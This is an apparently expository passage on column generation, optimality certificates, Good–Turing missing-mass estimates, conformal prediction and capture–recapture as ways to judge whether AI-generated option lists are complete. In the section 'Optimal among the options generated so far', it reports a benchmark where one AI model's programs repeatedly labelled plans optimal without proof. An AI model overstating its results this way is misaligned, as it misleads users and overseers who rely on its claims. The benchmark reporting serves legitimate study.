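Gilmore and Gomory's example shows the difference. A factory has an order for 20 pieces of length 2, 10 of length 3 and 20 of length 4. It can cut them from stock of length 5, 6 or 9, which costs 6, 7 or 10 respectively. Gilmore and Gomory first look for new patterns with a quick method. It fills the stock with whichever piece is worth most for its length, then with the next. This method finds five useful patterns and then no more.

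At that point the order costs 173⅓, and the prices of the three lengths are 2, 3⅓ and 5. For stock of length 9, the quick method proposes two pieces of length 4, worth 10, which only equals the cost of the stock. But one piece of each length fits exactly and is worth 10⅓. An exact search finds this pattern, and using it lowers the cost of the order to 170, the minimum. A planner who stopped when the quick method failed would have paid about 2% too much.

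Modern solvers still combine the two kinds of search. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Imperfect Is Perfect*, describe a solver for delivery routes that searches at three levels. The two quick levels do most of the searching but can miss routes. Only a complete run of the slow, exact level can end the process with a proof. *A Numerically-safe Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Length-Constrained Cycle Partition Problem* (2026) likewise warns that a heuristic search may miss the lowest reduced cost, so the usual lower bound on cost is no longer valid.

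A certificate does not always require an exact search. Ataei's proof works with any upper bound on the options' worth. At the first prices in the roll example, pieces of length 3 are worth 1/9 per unit of length and pieces of length 4 are worth 1/8. No pattern cut from a roll of length 10 can therefore be worth more than 10/8 = 1.25, so the order needs at least 20/1.25 = 16 rolls. This bound is weaker than 17.14, but it is valid and requires no search.

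The worth of the best option a search happens to find can't serve as this limit. If the search had looked only at (3,0) and (0,2), the highest worth it found would have been 1. Putting 1 into the formula would wrongly suggest that the order needs 20 rolls.

A set can also contain the best possible plan long before the solver can prove that the plan is best. Liu and Yang gave their solver the routes from the optimal solution to the first linear problem in advance, and it failed to finish on half of the hardest cases. It ran much faster with a varied pool of ordinary routes, which it drew on when the prices made them look worth adding. Liu and Yang's explanation is that several sets of prices can fit the same best plan, and at some of them other routes still seem worth adding. More varied routes help rule those prices out.

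### Neural networks as the options

*CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to neural networks. It takes a weighted average of several networks' outputs. The restricted master problem chooses the weights so that the average meets stated requirements on particular inputs, such as recognizing certain images correctly or keeping traffic within a link's capacity. Penalties for unmet requirements take the place of the imaginary supplier. The pricing problem is to train a new network that predicts well and helps meet the requirements with the highest prices.

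The stopping rule is valid for simple linear models because training can find the best one. With ordinary neural networks the problem is nonconvex, so training can settle on a network that no small change improves, even when a very different network would be better. A network with a negative reduced cost may therefore exist even if training doesn't find one. Magnouche and colleagues accept this and call the method a heuristic in such cases. For some small networks, mixed-integer programming can solve the pricing problem exactly, which makes the stopping rule valid again.

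They also suggest using the best reduced cost from repeated training runs to set an upper limit on how much a missing network could improve the result. As in the roll example, this doesn't work because the runs show that a network at least that good exists but don't rule out a better one.

If the average already meets every listed requirement, a program can verify that without solving the pricing problem. The missing certificate matters more when some requirements remain unmet. In one test with 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the system reached its limit of 400 networks with 69.7% of the requirements satisfied. Without a certificate, we can't tell whether other networks could have satisfied the rest.

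### Optimal among the options generated so far

A program can also search correctly and then report a stronger conclusion than the search supports. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models write programs for 81 planning problems, 36 of which called for column generation. They checked each program's answer and had another AI model read the program's code to see whether it used the required method.

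On one cutting-stock problem, Claude Sonnet 5's program returned a plan that used 87 pieces of stock and labelled it optimal. Commercial software had correctly reported that this was the best whole-number plan using the patterns generated so far, but the program had not checked whether other patterns would allow a better one. The true minimum was in fact 87, so the label was correct but unproven.

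The same shortcut would lead to a false claim in the roll example. With only the two starting patterns, the best whole-number plan uses 20 rolls. Software would correctly report this plan as optimal for those patterns, although 18 rolls are enough once the pattern (2,1) is available.

To prove that a whole-number plan is optimal, Cheng and colleagues compare its total with the fractional minimum after pricing has finished. If the total equals that minimum rounded up, as 18 equals 17.5 rounded up, no better plan exists. If the total is higher, a better plan may exist, and it may need a pattern that was never generated, because pricing generates only patterns that improve the fractional plan. Solvers settle such cases by dividing the problem into smaller ones and generating more patterns in each. Ataei notes that almost every problem of this kind has a whole-number plan that equals the rounded-up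 minimum, but some test cases are designed to make it hard to determine whether one exists.

The code reviewer rejected 108 programs, 96 of them for claiming an optimum without proof. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 92 of those 96, and eight of the 12 models never made the mistake. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 81 problems correctly on the first attempt. Of the 108 rejected programs, 93 had returned valid answers within 1% of the optimum, so checking only the answers would not have caught them. Cheng and colleagues did not review the accepted programs by hand, so some unproven claims may have passed.

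Claude Sonnet 5 corrected the 87-piece program after reading the reviewer's explanation. The new version returned the same plan but labeled it optimal only if it matched the bound. In ten fresh attempts without that explanation, the model made the same mistake every time.

A plan may be the best one even without a proof that it is. The researchers' own programs could not prove optimality on 27 of the 81 problems and labelled those answers "feasible", but 24 of the 27 had the optimal value.

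### The same loop in games

The double-oracle method applies this loop to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player starts with a short list of strategies. The method finds an equilibrium of this restricted game, in which neither player can gain by switching to another strategy on their list. It then finds each player's best response from the full game, adds it to that player's list and repeats. In *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016), the loop stops when both best responses are already on the lists.

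In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response to rock is paper, so each player adds paper. Both then play paper, since it beats rock, and add scissors, the best response to paper. With all three moves on the lists, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No move does better against that, so the loop stops.

Best responses replace the pricing problem and also bound the game's value before the loop ends. When both players have only rock, a player's current strategy loses at most one point against any reply, so the full game is worth at least −1 to that player. The player's best reply to the opponent's rock wins one point, so the game is worth at most +1. The two bounds meet at 0 when the loop stops.

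Approximate searches can still support a guarantee if their error has a known limit. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) considers searches that always come within a fixed factor of the best response, and looks for strategies within the same factor of the game's value. Similarly, in pricing, if a quick method always finds an option worth at least half as much as the best one, then no option is worth more than twice the one it finds. For strategies that vary continuously, such as an angle or a speed, the algorithm in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) stops at an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than a small chosen amount by switching strategies.

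The method can be slow even when each search is exact. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that in some games the number of rounds grows exponentially.

Searching for the opponent's best response could prevent the kind of omission in Yudkowsky's example of the optimizer that produces smiles. A search over everything the optimizer could do, scored by the optimizer's own goal, would find the microscopic smiling faces, but only if the description of the optimizer's possible actions includes them.

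### Which options a certificate covers

A certificate covers every option in the described family and none outside it. *Certified Bounds on the Measurement Cost of Molecular Hamiltonians* (Zahariev and Glezakou, 2026) gives an example. A quantum computer must repeat measurements many times to estimate a molecule's energy. The paper models a chain of four hydrogen atoms with eight quantum bits, each measured along one of three axes, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible settings.

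They found an efficient schedule that uses 69 of these settings. They then used prices that satisfy the required inequality for all 6,561 settings, which limits how much any missing setting could save. At one spacing between the atoms, no other choice from the family could reduce the number of measurements by more than 9.8%. At a wider spacing, the limit was 21.1%.

But adding settings from outside the family, which read several quantum bits jointly, reduced the number of measurements by at least 65.9% and 61.0% compared with the best the original family could achieve. The limits of 9.8% and 21.1% were correct for the original family, but someone who applied them to every possible measurement would have missed most of the available saving.

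The roll example has the same limitation. The solver never evaluates a roll of length 17, because the problem includes only rolls of length 10. A roll of length 17 can be cut into three pieces of length 3 and two of length 4 with no waste, and ten such rolls would fill the order exactly.

### When the method transfers to other decisions

To use column generation for a safety decision, a designer needs a description of all the possible options. The rules of the command language could provide one for the network agent that sends typed commands, but nobody has a description of every possible repair for the leaking chemical tank. The designer also needs a complete list of requirements, because a requirement that nobody has written down has no price, and the pricing problem may return an option that violates it.

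A complete description of the options is not enough if nobody can search them or prove a limit on how good they could be. "Every text of up to a thousand words" precisely describes a huge number of plans, but no known method can find the safest one or prove a useful limit on how safe one could be. Routes through a network are much easier to search. Kuroiwa and Lam note that many pricing problems amount to finding the shortest path under limits on resources such as time or capacity, and solvers have good exact methods for these. In Li and colleagues' route test, a program could therefore have checked the eight listed routes and also searched the whole network for a feasible one.

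The values must also combine as they do in the model. In the factory, two rolls cut the same way yield twice as many pieces as one, but safety measures often don't add up like this. Two alarms on the same power supply can fail together, and closing one of two leaking valves may not halve the danger.

Many systems also choose one option and can't mix several. If the factory could use only one pattern, its best choice would be (2,1), which would need 20 rolls to produce enough pieces of length 4. The bound of 17.5 would still hold, but no plan could come close to it. And when a single option has to meet every requirement, finding the best missing option is hardly easier than solving the original problem.

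Some options exist but have no known price until someone asks. Xu, Klibi and Montreuil (2026), in *Integrating Learning and Optimization for Open Transport Capacity Pooling under Disruption*, study companies that lose transport capacity in events such as storms. A company might lack refrigerated trucks from Atlanta to Tampa on a particular day. A public directory lists many firms that could help, but the company has to request a quote to learn whether a firm is available, what it can carry and what it charges. The company therefore can't calculate an offer's reduced cost beforehand.

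Xu and colleagues prove that the process would reach the best plan if the companies revealed every offer and made every calculation exactly. This guarantee does not hold when the number of requests is limited, and they state that stopping does not prove the plan is the best, because an unrevealed offer could still improve it.

Their system still uses what the current plan lacks to direct the search. It finds where the companies depend on emergency capacity and scales each shortage so that different kinds can be compared. It then divides each scaled shortage by one plus the number of requests already sent about it, and pursues the one with the highest result. This keeps the system from sending every request about the largest shortage. A separate model, trained on records of transport firms, predicts which firm to ask.

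With 80 requests, about 1% of the number an exhaustive search would take, the system recovered 19% to 43% of the value that outside transport could have added with full information. Choosing both the shortage and the firm at random recovered 2% to 6%. The firms were real, but the researchers simulated their availability, quantities and prices. Because the random baseline changed both choices, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from pursuing the right shortage and how much from choosing better firms.

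### Asking for what the set lacks

Part of column generation can still be used when the options are open-ended and no certificate is possible. A system can identify a requirement that none of the current options meets, then ask for one that does. If every plan for the leaking tank sends a worker close to it, the operators can ask for a plan that keeps everyone away. If every command on the network agent's list resets all the connections, the agent can ask for a command that resets only one.

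This differs from asking for more options, which may only produce variations on the same idea. It resembles prompting people with their objectives. But the formal loop accounts for all the requirements together, while a request based on only one requirement may produce an option that fails another. The keep-away plan might let the tank leak into a river, so the operators would still have to check each new option against the full list of requirements.

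The benefit for safety decisions is an inference. The nearest test, a simulation by Xu and colleagues, involved trucks and firms in a directory, not plans written by a language model. To test the benefit directly, researchers could give a model the same number of attempts at two kinds of request, one for more options and one that names the unmet requirement, and count how often each produces an acceptable option.

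Whoever makes the request must also know what is missing. A program can calculate this when the requirements are precise, but a person reviewing a list of plausible plans may not notice that they all share a fault. If the generator returns nothing useful, it may simply produce such an option rarely, and repeated sampling can help estimate how rarely.

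## Estimating from samples what has not been proposed

A run of failed draws limits how often a generator could be producing acceptable options. If each draw has probability p of being acceptable, the chance that n independent draws all fail is below 5% when p is above about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on p. After 300 failures in a row, the limit is about 1%.

At the 1% limit, another 300 draws would very probably include an acceptable option. After writing five unacceptable commands, a network agent could still have a 45% chance of writing an acceptable one on the next draw. Even the Pythia models that failed every programming problem 10,000 times could have a success rate of up to 0.03% on any one problem.

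The 95% applies to one prompt at a time. A developer who tests thousands of prompts this way should expect a few where the true rate is above the limit.

### The missing mass

The 3/n rule requires someone to check whether each draw is acceptable. Without such a check, a developer can still count how often new kinds of answer turn up. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw is of a kind not yet seen, and the usual estimate of it is the Good–Turing estimate:

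missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of draws

Suppose a model gives 50 answers, and 8 kinds of answer appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next answer will be of a new kind is 8/50 = 0.16, or about one in six.

I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Statisticians have used the same reasoning to estimate how many animal species a survey missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how they also used it to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used.

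The estimate works because any one of the 50 answers is new compared with the other 49 exactly when its kind appears only once in the whole sample. This is true of 8 answers, so an answer picked at random from the 50 has an 8 in 50 chance of being new after the other 49 draws. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact result that the expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1, equals the expected missing mass after n draws. After a single draw, the estimate is 1 for any model.

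Small samples give rough estimates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% probability, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42·√(ln(80)/n)

For 50 draws this error bound is 0.74, too large to be useful, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 10,300 draws. The bound has to hold for every possible generator, so the actual error is usually much smaller. But an estimate of zero deserves particular suspicion. If all 50 answers are of the same kind, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0, yet by the 3/n rule up to 6% of the model's answers could still be something else.

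If none of the kinds of answer seen so far is acceptable, the chance that the next draw is acceptable is at most the missing mass. It could be far lower, because new kinds of answer may also be unacceptable.

The number of missing kinds is a separate question, because a missing mass of 0.16 could consist of a few fairly common kinds or thousands of rare ones. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, estimate the minimum number of missing kinds as

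f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If three kinds appeared twice in the 50 answers, the estimate is 8 × 7/(2 × 4) = 7 missing kinds. Attempts to estimate the full number depend on how far researchers extrapolate. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a language model knows but has not yet expressed, and the share it counts as already expressed falls as the extrapolation extends further.

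### Grouping answers into kinds

All of these estimates depend on which answers count as the same. Suppose a model writes 50 plans for the leaking chemical tank, each worded differently. If each wording counts as a separate kind, every kind appears once and the estimated missing mass is 1. Grouping the plans by their main action, such as patching the tank or pumping it out, might give 0.16. If all 50 plans count as one kind, "repair the tank", the estimate is 0.

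For a safety decision, the grouping has to separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones. If a program grouped the network agent's safe single-connection reset with its blanket reset, the missing mass could be close to zero even though the agent had never proposed the safe command.

When a task has precise rules, as in d'Aliberti and colleagues' graph-colouring problems, a program can group answers exactly. For ordinary text, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. If the model mistakenly splits one kind of answer into several, more kinds usually appear only once, which raises the estimate, while merging different kinds usually lowers it.

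The company Snyk (2026) had AI models search the same code for security flaws five times with the same prompt. The models reported 161 distinct flaws that were not on the reference list from Snyk's own product. Eighty of these appeared in only one of the five repetitions, and 22 appeared in all five. On average, each repetition contributed 16 reports that the other four had missed, so a sixth would probably have added a similar number. Some of the one-off reports may be false alarms, and this estimate includes them along with real flaws.

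### Conformal prediction

The missing mass describes what the generator might still produce, but a user usually wants to know whether the right answer is already in the set. Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It requires calibration examples, which are questions whose right answers the developer already knows.

Suppose the developer has 99 questions with known answers. For each one, the developer records a score that is higher when the model gave the right answer a lower probability, commonly 1 minus that probability. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a cutoff. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

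If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the right answer 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a worse model usually produces larger sets.

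The method works directly when a program can go through every possible answer, as in a multiple-choice test. A program cannot list every possible text, so it has to work from a sample. If the right answer is not in the sample, the set will not contain it, whatever the cutoff.

### The "everything else" label

Noorani and colleagues' solution is an extra label, "everything else", which stands for every answer that the model has not produced. Their method, CPQ, first decides how many answers to draw. It keeps drawing while another answer would reduce the missing mass by a worthwhile amount, which it estimates as

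2 × (number of kinds seen exactly twice) / (number of draws)²

In the earlier example, with three kinds seen twice in 50 draws, the expected reduction in missing mass from the next draw is 6/2,500, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The formula uses kinds seen twice because an unseen kind with probability p has a chance p of turning up next, and if it does, the missing mass falls by p. The expected reduction therefore depends on p², as does the chance of seeing a kind twice. The developer sets the stopping point so that the average number of draws stays within a budget.

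CPQ then gives each sampled answer a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and gives the label "everything else" a score of 2 minus the estimated missing mass. The label therefore never scores lower than a sampled answer, and it enters the set only when the cutoff is 1 or more. With a cutoff of 1.7, for example, CPQ adds the label whenever the estimated missing mass is 0.3 or higher.

When the generator often misses the right answer, the method must sometimes use the "everything else" label. If the sample contains the right answer for 70% of questions and the target is 90%, at least 20% of the sets must include the label, even if the method identifies exactly which samples lack the right answer.

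Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on three tasks. Llama 3 8B attempted 250 questions on identifying shapes from drawing instructions and 250 on dates, and Mixtral 8x7B attempted 300 school maths problems. The researchers compared CPQ with conformal language modelling, which calibrates rules for when to stop sampling answers, and with SCOPE-Gen, a later variant. Neither method had an "everything else" label, so they added one to both. They gave CPQ the same average number of samples as the other methods. The table shows how often each method had to use the label.

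| Task | Target | Conformal language modelling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School maths | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

On all three tasks, CPQ used the label least and reached its target. It is therefore much better at avoiding uninformative sets.

However, a set that contains "everything else" always counts as correct, so a method could meet any target by adding that label every time. On the date questions, 71% of CPQ's sets counted as correct, including the 25% that contained the label. The other 46% listed the right answer without it. Since 75% of all sets left the label out, only about 61% of those contained the right answer, and a user who expected the 70% target to hold for them would be too confident. In maths, the corresponding figure is about 94%, close to the 95% target.

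The guarantee is an average over questions like the calibration questions, so it can hold even if the method always fails for one group. Suppose 5% of decisions are emergencies. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of ordinary decisions and for none of the emergencies, they still contain it 90.25% of the time overall, which meets a 90% target. If emergencies were missing from the calibration examples and later became common, the guarantee would no longer apply. Noorani and colleagues also warn that their estimates can be noisy when the model gives very few answers.

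### Robots that ask for help

An earlier system, KnowNo, allowed for the possibility that a robot's list of actions was incomplete. In Ren, Dixit and colleagues' *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model gives each choice a probability, and a cutoff set by conformal prediction determines which choices remain. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several choices remain, it asks a person, who can name a new action if the right one isn't listed.

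For example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. If both remain in the set, the robot asks which one the person means.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85% correct plans. The robot planned correctly in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. When it always followed the model's first choice without asking, it planned correctly in 62%. A simpler rule that added up the model's probabilities matched KnowNo's success rate but asked for help in 81% of trials. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the plan, and the robot completed the task in only 76% of trials, partly because a robot can drop things or fail to pick them up.

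A single calibration set can also be unrepresentative. With 400 examples and a nominal target of 85%, about one set in a hundred would give a true success rate of about 81% or less. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter cutoff to be 99% confident of reaching the target.

These success rates combine trials where the right action was on the list with any where it was not, so they do not measure how well the fifth choice works. If the right action were unlisted in 5% of cases, the robot could fail in all of them and still meet an 85% target.

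Later research has mostly tried to make the robot ask at better moments. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (*Introspective Planning*, 2024) point out that KnowNo sometimes asks when the instruction is clear and sometimes acts confidently on a wrong plan. They give the planner worked explanations of similar cases and also measure how often its sets contain unsafe actions. Success rates don't measure this, because a set counts as a success if it contains the right action, whatever else is in it.

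*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the planner to produce smaller sets, so it needs help less often. The planner chooses actions from a fixed list of every valid combination of a skill and an object, such as "pick up" and "key". The method therefore avoids the problem of unlisted options by assuming the list is complete.

Newer robots often have no list of options, because one model turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small program to recognize from the model's uncertainty when such a robot needs help. In failed episodes, the program called for help on 47% of steps, compared with 12% for a conformal cutoff. It also called slightly more often in successful episodes, on 4.7% of steps compared with 3.1%. These results required experts to label every step in the training data. With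 labels only for whole episodes, the program did no better than the conformal cutoff at calling for help in failed episodes. A call for help indicates that the robot may be about to fail, but not whether a better action was missing from its repertoire.

### Overlap between proposers

If two proposers work separately, the overlap between their lists gives another estimate of how many options both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are already marked.

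Suppose one model proposes 40 distinct options and another proposes 30, with 15 on both lists. The first model found half of the second model's options, so it may have found half of all the options there are. That suggests a total of 80:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of options on both. Together the lists contain 55 different options, so the estimate implies 25 are missing from both. Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of about 78. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have long used these methods to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed.

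The calculation assumes that the first proposer is as likely to find an option that the second missed as one that the second found. This assumption fails when the proposers share blind spots. Suppose there are two models and 100 options, 50 of them easy to find and 50 so unusual that neither model proposes them. Each model independently finds 60% of the easy options, so each list has 30 options and about 18 appear on both. The estimated total is 30 × 30/18 = 50, which leaves out every unusual option. Adding more models with the same blind spot would not correct the estimate.

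Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs, in tests where the true total was known. In the main test, two programs that forwarded log records failed at the same time, so both logs often lost the same actions. Estimates from these two logs were an average of 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Their 95% intervals contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs. Half of the intervals were less than four actions wide, so the estimates looked very precise.

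Adding a record of the system's final state, which did not pass through those programs, raised the number of successful intervals to 269. If the 23 other runs that Theodoro excluded for technical faults all count as failures, the result is 269 of 300. An extra source can therefore help a lot if it misses different things from the others. But the estimate can't be used to detect a gap that the sources share, so Theodoro recommends checking the design of the system instead.

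Matching matters here as much as grouping does for the missing mass. If a program fails to recognize the same option on two lists, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too high. False matches can also distort the estimate. In one of Theodoro's simulated tests, matching records by what the action did rather than by an exact identifier reduced the share of intervals containing the true total from about 95% to 40%.

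Language models seem to share blind spots, although the clearest evidence comes from models acting as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. It calculates that the nine were worth about two independent judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated another model's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Models that propose options might share fewer blind spots, but a developer should not assume that they miss different options.

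### Options the generator never produces

Sampling shows what a generator is likely to produce under the same conditions, but gives no information about a good option that the generator never produces. Spangher and colleagues make this point about their own estimate, which covers options their sampling process has not yet drawn, but not those that no such process could find. Unlike sampling, column generation starts from a description of all the options, so it can set limits on ones it has never produced.

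A low missing mass may therefore mean only that the generator repeats itself. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same answer every time, so the estimated missing mass is 0 after two draws, whether or not the answer is good. The models that found at most four kinds of correct solution in 512 attempts at d'Aliberti and colleagues' Python problems are nearly as repetitive. If nearly all the attempts were correct, at most three of those kinds could have appeared just once, and the estimated missing mass among correct answers would be no more than about 0.6%, even though hundreds of correct solutions would still be missing.

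People can mistake a lack of further ideas for a sign that few options remain. A high missing mass is more useful evidence because it shows that the list is incomplete and more draws will probably add to it.

Developers need options from another source to find out what a generator never proposes. They could collect past decisions in which someone found an unusual but acceptable option, give the generator the same information that person had, and count how often it proposes that option. If the option never appears in 300 draws, the generator probably proposes it less than 1% of the time, and the developers know exactly which option is missing.
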